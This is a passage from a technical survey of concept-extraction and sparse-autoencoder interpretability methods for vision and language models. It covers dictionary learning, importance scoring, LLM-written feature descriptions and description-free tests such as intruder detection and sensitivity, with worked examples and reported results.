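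One can also change how the vector is computed without changing the scoring. Within TCAV, *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the usual classifier, a support vector machine, with a faster calculation and produces similar explanations.

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed that limit with a method called ACE. ACE cuts 50 images of a class into segments at three resolutions, resizes each segment to fill the network's input, and clusters the segments by their activations. It treats each cluster as a concept and scores the concept's importance with TCAV, though Ghorbani and colleagues note that any other importance score could be used instead.

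Ghorbani and colleagues also tested ACE's concepts and importance scores separately. To test the concepts, they asked 30 people to pick the odd one out among six image segments. People were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with human-labelled concepts. These results would have been the same if the network had ignored the concepts. To test the importance scores, they removed each image's five most important concepts. The network then misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Surprisingly, players' jerseys ranked above the ball in importance for basketball. Of the 50 training images they inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

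### Extraction as a factorisation

Fel and colleagues collect the activations of many images of one class in a matrix A, with one row per image. Extraction then means finding a matrix of coefficients U and a dictionary V such that

```
A ≈ U Vᵀ,   with the squared error ‖A − U Vᵀ‖² as small as possible
```

Each column of V is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one image. The methods differ in the constraint they add:

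| Method | Constraint | Where it appears | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of U is a single 1 and otherwise zeros | ACE | Each activation counts as one concept only |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Concept vectors are at right angles to each other | A variant of ICE | Concepts follow the directions of greatest variation |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers in U or V | ICE, CRAFT | Concepts add up and never cancel |
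| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes U from A, with at most K non-zero entries per row | SAE pipelines | A few concepts per activation, from a dictionary that can be very large |

These constraints affect which concepts a method can find. If every picture of a dog contains a dog's head, the head adds little variation, so PCA may miss it. NMF can describe a picture as part head and part grass, but K-means can't.

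ICE and CRAFT both use NMF to extract concepts from activations. ICE applies it before the network averages the activations over image positions, so its concepts have locations, while CRAFT applies it after the averaging has discarded location. ICE scores importance with TCAV. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which are computed by randomly scaling the concepts' coefficients and measuring how much of the resulting variation in the output involves each concept, alone or in combination with others.

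### Judging the concepts

Fel and colleagues compared three extraction methods on the last layer before the classifier's output, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. For the network ResNet50 they found:

| | Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | Share of zero coefficients (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Distance between original and reconstructed distributions (lower is better) | Distance to nearest real activation (lower is better) |
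|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, matched them one to one, and compared the directions of each pair. They recommend NMF as the best compromise. NMF doesn't have the best score to itself in any column here, so the recommendation depends on how much weight one gives each property, and on earlier studies in which people found NMF concepts easy to interpret. The instability column may be somewhat unfair to PCA. NMF and K-means vectors have no negative entries, so they are never more than 90 degrees apart and even unrelated concepts look fairly similar, while PCA's vectors can point in opposite directions.

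None of these five measures uses the classifier's output. Fel and colleagues point out that a "grass" concept may help to reconstruct the activations for a photograph of a St Bernard without affecting the decision to call it a St Bernard. Suppose an activation has two entries, (3, 1), and the class score is the second entry. Let the grass concept be the direction (1, 0) and the dog's head (0, 1), so their coefficients are 3 and 1. Dropping grass removes 90% of the activation's squared length but leaves the score at 1, while dropping the head removes 10% and reduces the score to 0. An extraction method that could keep only one of these concepts would keep grass if it minimised reconstruction error.

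### Judging the importance scores

To score importance, Fel and colleagues feed the reconstructed activation uVᵀ into the rest of the network, g, and measure how the output responds to changes in u. This is ordinary attribution applied to concepts instead of pixels. TCAV's derivative and CRAFT's Sobol indices are two such methods, and Fel and colleagues adapted seven more from pixel attribution.

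Concept deletion and insertion adapt the deletion and insertion tests used on scanned pages. They set concept coefficients to zero or restore them, starting with the most important concepts, rather than masking or uncovering parts of an image. A third test, μFidelity, removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in output with the sum of their importance scores. On ResNet50, importance scores generally did better on all three tests in later layers.

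All three tests start from the reconstruction, uVᵀ. The relative errors in the table are above one half, so the reconstruction's class score may differ from the real image's score, and none of these tests would detect the difference. Anyone using this kind of pipeline should compare the two scores first.

Attribution also scores concepts for single images, and Fel and colleagues used these scores to study the network's mistakes. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the top concept in 90% of images. When the top concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the images correctly.

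### The penultimate layer

Many classifiers end with a linear layer, so the class score is y = aW + b, where a is the activation at the penultimate layer and W holds the weights for the class. Substituting a = uVᵀ gives

```
y = u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + uₖsₖ + b,   where sᵢ = vᵢᵀW
```

Each concept adds uᵢsᵢ to the score regardless of the other concepts, so removing a group of concepts lowers the score by the sum of their contributions. Removing the concepts with the largest contributions first therefore lowers the score fastest. Fel and colleagues prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank concepts in this order, so these methods get the best possible results on concept deletion and insertion. In a second theorem, they prove that the four methods are also optimal for μFidelity.

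If two concepts have coefficients (4, 1) and output weights s = (0.5, 1), with b = 0, the class score is 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 3.

| Method | Calculation | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Weight times coefficient | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, from zero | Average gradient along the path, times the coefficient | 2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | Drop in score when the concept goes to zero | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
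| RISE | Mean score with this concept fully on and the other at random strength | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Plain gradient | Weight alone | 0.5 | 1 |

(The paper's appendix gives half these values for integrated gradients, which is a slip that doesn't affect the ranking.)

The plain gradient ranks concept 2 first. Deleting concept 2 and then concept 1 takes the score from 3 to 2 to 0, while the reverse order takes it from 3 to 1 to 0. The gradient correctly measures how much one more unit of each concept would raise the score, and this is larger for concept 2, but it doesn't measure how much each concept contributes to the current score. TCAV has a further problem at this layer because the gradient is the same for every image. For a given CAV, the sensitivity is therefore positive either for all images or for none, so the TCAV score can only be 1 or 0. Ghorbani and colleagues used an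 earlier layer, where intermediate values are possible.

A builder who works at the penultimate layer can therefore pick any of the four optimal methods and get the same ranking. What can still change the ranking is the dictionary. Keep the activation at (4, 1) and the classifier's weights at W = (0.5, 1), and describe the activation with two different pairs of concepts:

| Concept vectors | Coefficients | Contributions to the score |
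|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| (1, 0) and (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |

Both pairs of concepts reconstruct the activation exactly, without negative numbers. They share their first concept, but it ranks first in one explanation and second in the other. As with the merged AND and OR inputs, the fact that the four methods agree is not evidence that the units are right.

Fel, Wang and colleagues used the theorem to compare tasks in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025). They extracted 32,000 concepts from DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, and attached separate linear output layers for classification, depth estimation and segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object). They scored each concept's importance to a task by multiplying its average coefficient by its output weight for that task. The tasks relied on different concepts, often with little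 overlap. Segmentation relied on concepts for the borders of objects, while classification used some concepts that were active everywhere except on the object. The dictionary and the scoring formula were the same for every task, so neither can explain these differences.

### Why the theorem fails in earlier layers

Fel and colleagues stress that their result holds only at the penultimate layer. At earlier layers, the rest of the network is nonlinear, so the effect of one concept can depend on how much of another is present. If the coefficients are still (4, 1) and the rest of the network computes max(0, 0.5u₁ + u₂ − 2), the output for this image is 1.

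| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, from zero | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |

Removing either concept takes the output to zero, so occlusion scores them equally. Integrated gradients gives each concept a third of its gradient × input score because the output doesn't change over the first two thirds of the path from zero. The methods score the same concepts differently here, so anyone building an explanation from earlier layers has to test the importance method as well as the dictionary.

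Working at the penultimate layer avoids this problem but explains less. The scores show how the classifier weighs concepts it has already computed, but not how it came to detect a dog's head or why it detected one in a picture of a cushion.

### Dictionaries since 2023

Since 2023, much of the work in vision has moved from NMF to sparse autoencoders, which scale better and reconstruct activations more accurately but are less stable. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) retrained dictionaries on DINOv2 with different random seeds and measured the average cosine similarity of matched concepts, so a higher score here means greater stability. A standard TopK SAE, which keeps only the K largest coefficients, explained 89.5% of the variation in the activations but scored 0.54 on stability. Two variants of NMF scored about 0.93 but explained only 67% and 55%. As a first approximation,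 *Archetypal SAE* interprets a score near 0.5 as half the concepts surviving a rerun, but the same average could also result from every concept changing somewhat.

Their remedy builds each concept vector as a weighted average of real activations. In practice, they use 32,000 K-means cluster centres in place of the full data and allow small deviations from these averages. This relaxed archetypal SAE explained 89.3% of the variation and scored 0.93 on stability. They also measured how closely the best-matching concept vector for each class aligned with the classifier's weights. On the network ConvNeXt, with 32,000 concepts, alignment was 0.17 for the TopK SAE and 0.56 for the loosest archetypal version. With 512 concepts, however, that version did worse than the TopK SAE.

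Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability came from the starting point. Every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, while the standard SAEs began from different random ones. Brzozowski and Chung separated the two factors on DINOv2 activations, measuring the distance between the final dictionaries of two runs:

| Dictionary | Distance between runs (lower is better) | Variation explained |
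|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Standard SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

With a shared start, the standard SAE was more stable than the archetypal one. When archetypal SAEs were instead started from different random dictionaries, on a small language model, the distance between runs after 50 million tokens was about 0.35, against 0.17 for standard SAEs. The experiments are small. The vision test used only pictures of rabbits and one set of hyperparameters, and the random-start test did not cover vision. They still show that the original comparison couldn't separate the effect of the archetypal constraint from that of the shared start. They don't test the separate result on better alignment with classifier weights.

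Stability scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers varied the same thing. *FaCT* (2025) reports scores of 0.76 and 0.70 for two layers of DenseNet-121, but it compared SAEs with different sparsity settings, whereas the archetypal study changed the seed.

Other work tries to make independent runs agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show theoretically that separate training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries. Their modified TopK SAE is more stable and reconstructs better. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace part of the problem to the encoder, which computes the coefficients in a single pass. In artificial data with known concepts, one SAE recovered the dictionary almost perfectly (0.98 out of 1), but its coefficients had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones.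 Searching for the best coefficients for each sample with the same dictionary raised the correlation to 0.98. The search barely helped when the dictionary was badly wrong. A representation can thus fail in its concept vectors or in its coefficients, and recomputing the coefficients while keeping the dictionary unchanged helps to tell which.

The paper's own method, ConSDL, runs this search throughout training. Across two vision and two language models, its dictionaries scored 0.84 on stability, about 2% above the best of six other SAEs, and its coefficients were about 13% more consistent than the best alternative. The comparison did not include archetypal SAEs. In the artificial data, dictionaries that agreed across runs tended to be closer to the true concepts (correlation 0.90), which supports using stability as a check where those concepts are unknown.

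Near-duplicate concepts can inflate a stability score, however. Without its penalty on similar concepts, ConSDL scored 0.85 on the vision model CLIP, but 5,564 of its 12,288 concept vectors were near-duplicates. The full method scored 0.78 with one duplicate. A stability score should therefore come with a count of duplicates.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, question whether a dictionary should be judged mainly by reconstruction. An ordinary SAE is trained as if neighbouring image patches were unrelated, so its map of "grass" may have holes in the middle of a lawn. Their Spatial-SAE encourages neighbouring patches to share concepts and handles local detail separately. On DINOv2, a measure of how well single concepts detect labelled classes rose from 57.5 to 65.4, and a language model rated the concepts as more interpretable.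 Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine spatial detail, which Mencattini and colleagues accept because they consider such detail unimportant for concepts. One can test whether it matters to a particular classifier by feeding it the reconstructed activations and comparing its outputs with those from the original activations.

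## Learned features and their written descriptions in language models

A vision researcher can judge a learned concept by looking at the images that activate it. For a language model, someone has to read text to find out what each feature responds to, and an SAE may have over a hundred thousand features. Researchers now mostly use other language models to do this reading. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023) introduced the approach for single neurons. GPT-4 described each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and then scored its own descriptions. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but most scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

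Part of the trouble lay in the units, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced neurons with SAE features and got much higher scores. Their pipeline, which many later studies follow, has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the activations of one layer.
2. Run the language model on a large body of text and record where each feature is active, or "fires".
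3. Show some of those texts to an *explainer model*, a language model that writes a description of the feature.
4. Give the description to a *scorer model*, a language model that uses it to predict where the feature fires.

The first step produces the representation, and the third step is the explanation procedure. The choice of texts and the scorer also affect the final score.

### Training the autoencoder

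For an activation vector a, the SAE computes

```
encoder:    z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)
decoder:    â = W_dec z + b_dec
training:   minimise the average of  ‖a − â‖² + λ Ω(z)
```

The encoder turns a into z, which has one number per feature, and σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its number in z and adds up the results. Ω is a penalty on activity, often the sum of the entries of z, and λ sets its weight. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, stresses that this objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity. Meeting the objective does not establish that the features match concepts that the model uses.

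The penalty can even discourage clean features. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for law and (0, 1) for tax, so a text about tax law has the activation (1, 1). A "law" feature and a "tax" feature can reconstruct it with an entry of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature whose direction lies halfway between them, also of length 1, can reconstruct it with one entry of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training can therefore produce a "tax law" feature that replaces both, while the "law" feature stays off for tax law. Researchers call this *absorption*. The description "law" will then fail on texts about tax law because of a flaw in the feature itself.

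Penalizing the sum of the entries also shrinks the activations that remain. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of features, but that number may be too small for a complicated text and too large for a simple one. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an artificial test with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98% of them when it kept 20 per input but only 23% when it kept 50. JumpReLU SAEs instead learn a cut-off below which a feature counts as off.

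### Collecting texts

The choice of texts determines which features can be described. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. Of the 131,000 SAE features per layer, 15% never fired. On the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried to activate 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that a public database listed as dead. They wrote prompts from the words each feature promotes in the model's output. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output), but only 9% from the MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately). Most of the revived features fired on a prompt that contained only a start-of-text marker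 and one token. This shows that the features can fire, but gives little evidence of whether they do so in ordinary text.

### Which examples the explainer model sees

Paulo and colleagues show the explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. These passages can be the ones that activate the feature most strongly, or a sample from the whole range of activation. The strongest examples usually share a clear pattern that leads to a short description, but it may not cover weaker activations. A sample from the whole range includes more of the feature's activations but can make the pattern harder to identify.

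Two of their features show both outcomes. The scores give the share of correct answers, first for whole texts (detection) and then for marked words (fuzzing):

| Feature | Examples shown | Description, in short | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strongest | Buffers that separate or protect things | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Whole range | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.93 | 0.95 |
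| 2 | Strongest | Food, leftovers and eating | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Whole range | Words next to prepositions and articles | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The first feature seems to respond partly to the letters "buff". This was not apparent from the strongest examples, so the description made the feature look more like a single concept than it is.

Descriptions written from examples across the whole activation range scored higher on average. But the test texts came equally from each tenth of that range, which favours descriptions written from a similar sample. Paulo and colleagues note that the advantage would disappear if they tested only on the strongest examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) attributes its descriptions' low recall (the share of active texts they identify) to the same mismatch between the examples used for writing and testing.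 A builder should therefore first decide whether the description is meant to cover every activation or only the strong ones.

Another option is to show the explainer less text. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) hide every token except those that activated the feature or contributed much to its activation through attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. One feature in Gemma 2 2B activated on names and nouns with no obvious common theme. The remaining tokens showed that each name or noun referred to something already mentioned, or came with a word such as "the" or "this".

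### Inputs or effects on outputs

A description can also cover a feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, the descriptions of its input and output suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

One study compared feature descriptions based on activating texts with descriptions based on two kinds of output evidence: the words that the feature's direction promotes according to the model's output weights, and the words whose scores change most when the researcher turns the feature up. Each description was tested in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the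 output test, a judge model read three sets of generated text and had to pick the set produced with the feature turned up, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, while those based on output evidence usually did better on the output test. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the pass rate on the output test was 49% with activating texts and 57% with the output weights. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence raised the pass rate on the input test by about ten percentage points over activating texts alone. Someone who wants to steer a model should at least include output evidence, though it works less well for features that are hard to express in words, such as a feature for a token's position.

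The choice between describing a feature's inputs or its effects also matters when interpreting a low score. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires wherever such a word is likely to come next, and these contexts have little else in common. The description of its inputs scored only 0.6 on detection because the feature is better described by its effect, which is easy to state.

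### The choice of explainer model

In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, more capable explainers scored higher, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. A year later, Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were close to a human. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not noticeably help. The cheaper model was therefore a sensible choice for their pipeline, where describing a million features cost about $200. If people and two quite different models score similarly, the limit probably lies in the features, the examples or the scoring. These models are now old, so the comparison is worth repeating on a few hundred features when using a current one.

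### Descriptions from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, propose to do without both the texts and the explainer model. They treat a feature as a pair of vectors: e, the row of W_enc that determines when it fires, and d, the column of W_dec that it adds to the activations. The language model has an embedding matrix W_E, which turns input tokens into vectors, and an output matrix W_U, which turns vectors into scores for the next token. With one row per token in each matrix,

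```
scores for tokens that switch the feature on   =  W_E · e
scores for tokens that the feature promotes    =  W_U · norm(d)
```

where norm is the scaling that the model applies before its output matrix. The highest-scoring tokens serve as the description. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold". The second formula is the output-weight method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, except that they had an explainer model turn the tokens into a description.

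Many lists make no sense, so Liu and Deng keep a feature only if it passes three tests. Its top ten tokens must have similar spellings and embeddings, and its effect must be concentrated on a few tokens. With the second formula, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. Because these shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, they don't measure how many features have a meaning. The pattern across layers was more stable when they varied the cut-offs. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features passed on the tokens they promote, but over half did in the last layer. Early features passed mostly on the tokens that switch them on.

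To check the lists against the model's behaviour, Liu and Deng set features to zero on texts where they fired and measured the change in the top token's score. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, the change was larger than for a comparable feature that had failed the tests. The top token therefore predicts a direct effect on the output, but it may not describe everything the feature does. Liu and Deng also found features that mainly change what the next layer attends to, which a list of tokens cannot express.

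Golimblevskaia and colleagues had already described features from weights in 2025, using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate an MLP layer's output from its input. They ran each candidate token through the model and kept only those that activated the feature. This left usable descriptions for 59% of features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the other features seem to depend on context, which single tokens don't provide. Ordinary descriptions of these features also scored poorly. Weights therefore can't simply replace texts, but they provide a second description of the same feature from independent evidence.

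### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the scorer model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the true activations t:

```
simulation  =  Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(tᵢ − t̄)  /  √( Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² )
```

Suppose a feature fires only on the second of four tokens, with activations (0, 8, 0, 0). The prediction (0, 1, 0, 0) gets a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. The prediction (0, 5, 5, 0) gets 0.58, because it also gives the third token a high value.

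Detection asks only whether the feature fires anywhere in a text, and fuzzing asks whether the marked tokens are the ones on which it fires:

```
detection  =  ½ · ( share of active texts accepted  +  share of inactive texts rejected )
fuzzing    =  ½ · ( share of correct markings accepted  +  share of wrong markings rejected )
```

These scores are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 0.5. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the AUC for both detection and fuzzing. For detection, this is the chance that a text that activates the feature gets a higher rating than one that doesn't. With Paulo and colleagues' standard settings, the median feature scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51 on both.

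Each scoring method can miss flaws in a description. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Simulation favours the broad description, partly because researchers usually run it only on texts where the feature fires. Detection and fuzzing also use texts where the feature doesn't fire, though randomly chosen ones may be too easy to reject.

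The same description can also score well by one method and poorly by another. In Paulo and colleagues' study, the description of one feature as verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, the scorer could match a marked "is" to the description, but in detection the description was too vague to show which sentences would activate the feature. The description of a feature that fires on parts of web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because in simulation the scorer had to work out which parts.

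Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using detection and fuzzing together. But van der Ben and colleagues found that only rewording the descriptions changed fuzzing scores for individual features a lot, and detection and simulation scores much less, so a fuzzing score for one feature needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

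### One score, two possible faults

Suppose the scorer judges 20 active and 20 inactive texts for each of three features, and applies every description correctly:

| Feature | Fires on | Description | Active texts right | Inactive texts right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 texts on tax law, 10 on knitting | "tax law" | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.75 |
| B | 20 texts on tax law | "formal writing" | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.75 |
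| C | 10 texts on income tax, 10 on customs duty | "income tax" | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.75 |

For feature A, the scorer accepts the tax texts and rejects the knitting ones. The fault is in the feature, which combines two unrelated topics. The description "tax law or knitting" would raise the score to 1, but the feature would still combine both topics. For feature B, the scorer wrongly accepts ten formal texts on other subjects. The feature is fine, and changing the description to "tax law" fixes the problem. A builder who saw only the two scores of 0.75 would not know whether to retrain the SAE or rewrite the description.

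Reporting the two halves of the score separately distinguishes A from B, but not A from C. Feature C responds to a coherent subject, taxation, but its description is too narrow. To tell C from A, someone has to read the missed texts and judge whether they belong with the others. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for this because a low score does not separate failures of the SAE from failures of the explainer. Tests that need no description also avoid the problem.

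### SAE practice in late 2026

Lamsiyah and colleagues survey work up to 12 October 2026. Their main criticism is that researchers often treat different successes as one. An SAE may recover the right units, its features may have accurate descriptions, the features may be part of the model's own computation, and they may be useful for a task, but none of these implies the others. Of the studies that use or compare existing SAEs, the survey lists 64 that describe features, 55 that edit the model or build something with them, and only 7 that trace how features depend on one another. A study can appear in more than one of these groups.

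The survey rates the evidence for a feature's description as weak if it consists only of chosen activating examples, moderate if the description correctly predicts which new texts activate the feature, and strong if the description also distinguishes the feature from similar ones. By this standard, a good detection score against random inactive texts is moderate evidence at best.

Whether SAEs beat simpler tools depends on the task and the comparison. On one benchmark for controlling a model's output language, a direction computed from the activations scored 84.5, while one computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not come entirely from the SAE. In text classification, SAE features outperformed the model's activations at the last token. In another study, their advantage shrank once the baseline could also combine information from all tokens.

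Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a classifier trained on the raw activations when researchers know the target, and with a direction taken directly from the activations when they want to control the output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is more worthwhile when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, or want one set of features for many questions. In exploratory work, researchers have no labels to check the features against, so they rely most on the written descriptions.

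## Testing the representation without a written explanation

A low description score can result from a problem with either the feature or the description, so the most direct way to judge features is to test them without descriptions. The table lists five kinds of test that do this, starting with those that need only a trained SAE and some text.

| Test | What it measures | What a good result leaves open |
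|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection | Whether the texts that activate a feature have something in common | Whether the feature misses similar texts |
| Sensitivity | How often the feature fires on new texts of the same kind | Whether the feature is an accident of one training run |
| Stability | Whether another training run finds the same feature | Whether the feature means anything |
| Task benchmarks | Whether a few features can pick out a known concept | Whether the model uses those features |
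| Interchange interventions | Whether swapping features changes the output as a hypothesis predicts | Whether the unedited model works that way |

All of these scores also need a baseline from a random model or a partly random SAE.

### Intruder detection

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show an evaluator five short texts. Four activate the feature being tested, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features. The evaluator tries to pick the intruder, which random guessing would do 20% of the time. The active tokens are marked in the four activating texts, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder so that the evaluator can't identify it by a lack of marks. The four activating texts come from the same decile of the feature's activation strength, and the feature's score is the evaluator's average accuracy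 across all ten deciles.

This test can separate features that detection could not, such as the three that all scored 0.75 in the earlier example. The two with coherent subjects would score 1 on intruder detection, because their four texts clearly belong together. For the mixed feature, which fires on both tax law and knitting, suppose that each activating text is equally likely to be about either topic and that the evaluator recognises every topic:

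| The four activating texts | Chance of this draw | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All on one topic | 1/8 | 1 |
| Three on one topic, one on the other | 1/2 | 1/2, because two of the five texts stand alone |
| Two on each topic | 3/8 | 1, because only the intruder stands alone |

The average is 1/8 + 1/4 + 3/8 = 75%. The mixed feature scores lower than the coherent ones but far above chance, so a fairly high score doesn't prove that a feature has a single meaning. With more unrelated topics, the score falls towards 20%.

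Paulo and Belrose tried the test on 56 features from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. People found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the features much as people's scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but were usually lower.

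Language models' intruder scores correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing and 0.59 with detection, the two low-compute ways of scoring a description. A correlation of 0.59 means that one score accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other, so a builder who has only detection scores will misjudge many features.

In a variant of the test, all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the activations. If features were either on or off and had one meaning each, evaluators could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time. It found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Perhaps the weak examples have so little in common that the strong one looks typical. Whatever the reason, a feature's strong activations don't reliably show what its weak ones mean.

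Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that takes much less compute, replacing the evaluator with a small embedding model that turns each text into a vector. If the activating texts have something in common, their vectors should be closer to one another than to the vectors of other texts. These scores correlated with human intruder scores at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for a language model's scores, probably because the embedding model represents the whole text and can't interpret the marks around the active tokens. A feature that responds to one word in varied contexts will therefore look incoherent.

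One objection to intruder detection is that the evaluator is itself a kind of explanation procedure. To find the intruder, a language model has to work out what the other four texts share, which is close to forming a description without writing it down. Paulo and Belrose answer that human judgement is the standard, and that a language model is a valid evaluator only to the extent that it agrees with people. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell when it is active, even if nobody can put the rule into words. On 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

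This is a reasonable answer, but the evidence for it is limited. Paulo and Belrose did the human evaluation themselves, and the comparison between people used only three to five trials per feature. The result also depends on the evaluator. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, so a builder who used it would conclude that almost no feature is interpretable. Removing the description leaves only the evaluation procedure, which is easy to check by repeating the test with another model or a person.

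A good feature can also get a low score. The feature that promotes words about reputation, for example, would probably fail this test, just as it failed detection.

### Sensitivity to similar texts

Intruder detection uses only texts that activate the feature, so it can't reveal the texts the feature misses. To measure these misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and have it write ten more of the same kind. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it. They don't give the model a description of the feature, because in early trials adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

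The two tests catch different faults. Suppose absorption has left a "law" feature that stays off for tax law, and that two of the ten new texts happen to concern tax law:

| Feature fires on | Intruder detection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Taxation | 1 | 1 |
| Tax law and knitting | 0.75 | 1 |
| Law, except tax law | 1 | 0.8 |

Tian and colleagues ran the test on an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with an automated description score. Of 1,347 features with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though 82 is only 6% of the 1,347. The real share could be higher, because they tested only features that fire fairly often and still fire when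 the text around the active token is cut short. About four fifths of the features in SAEs of this size did not meet those conditions.

A low score might mean that the language model wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. Unsuitable texts therefore don't seem to explain the low scores. But the test doesn't show whether the feature misses texts arbitrarily or follows a narrower rule that neither people nor the language model identified. Either way, someone who has read the examples will expect the feature to activate when it doesn't.

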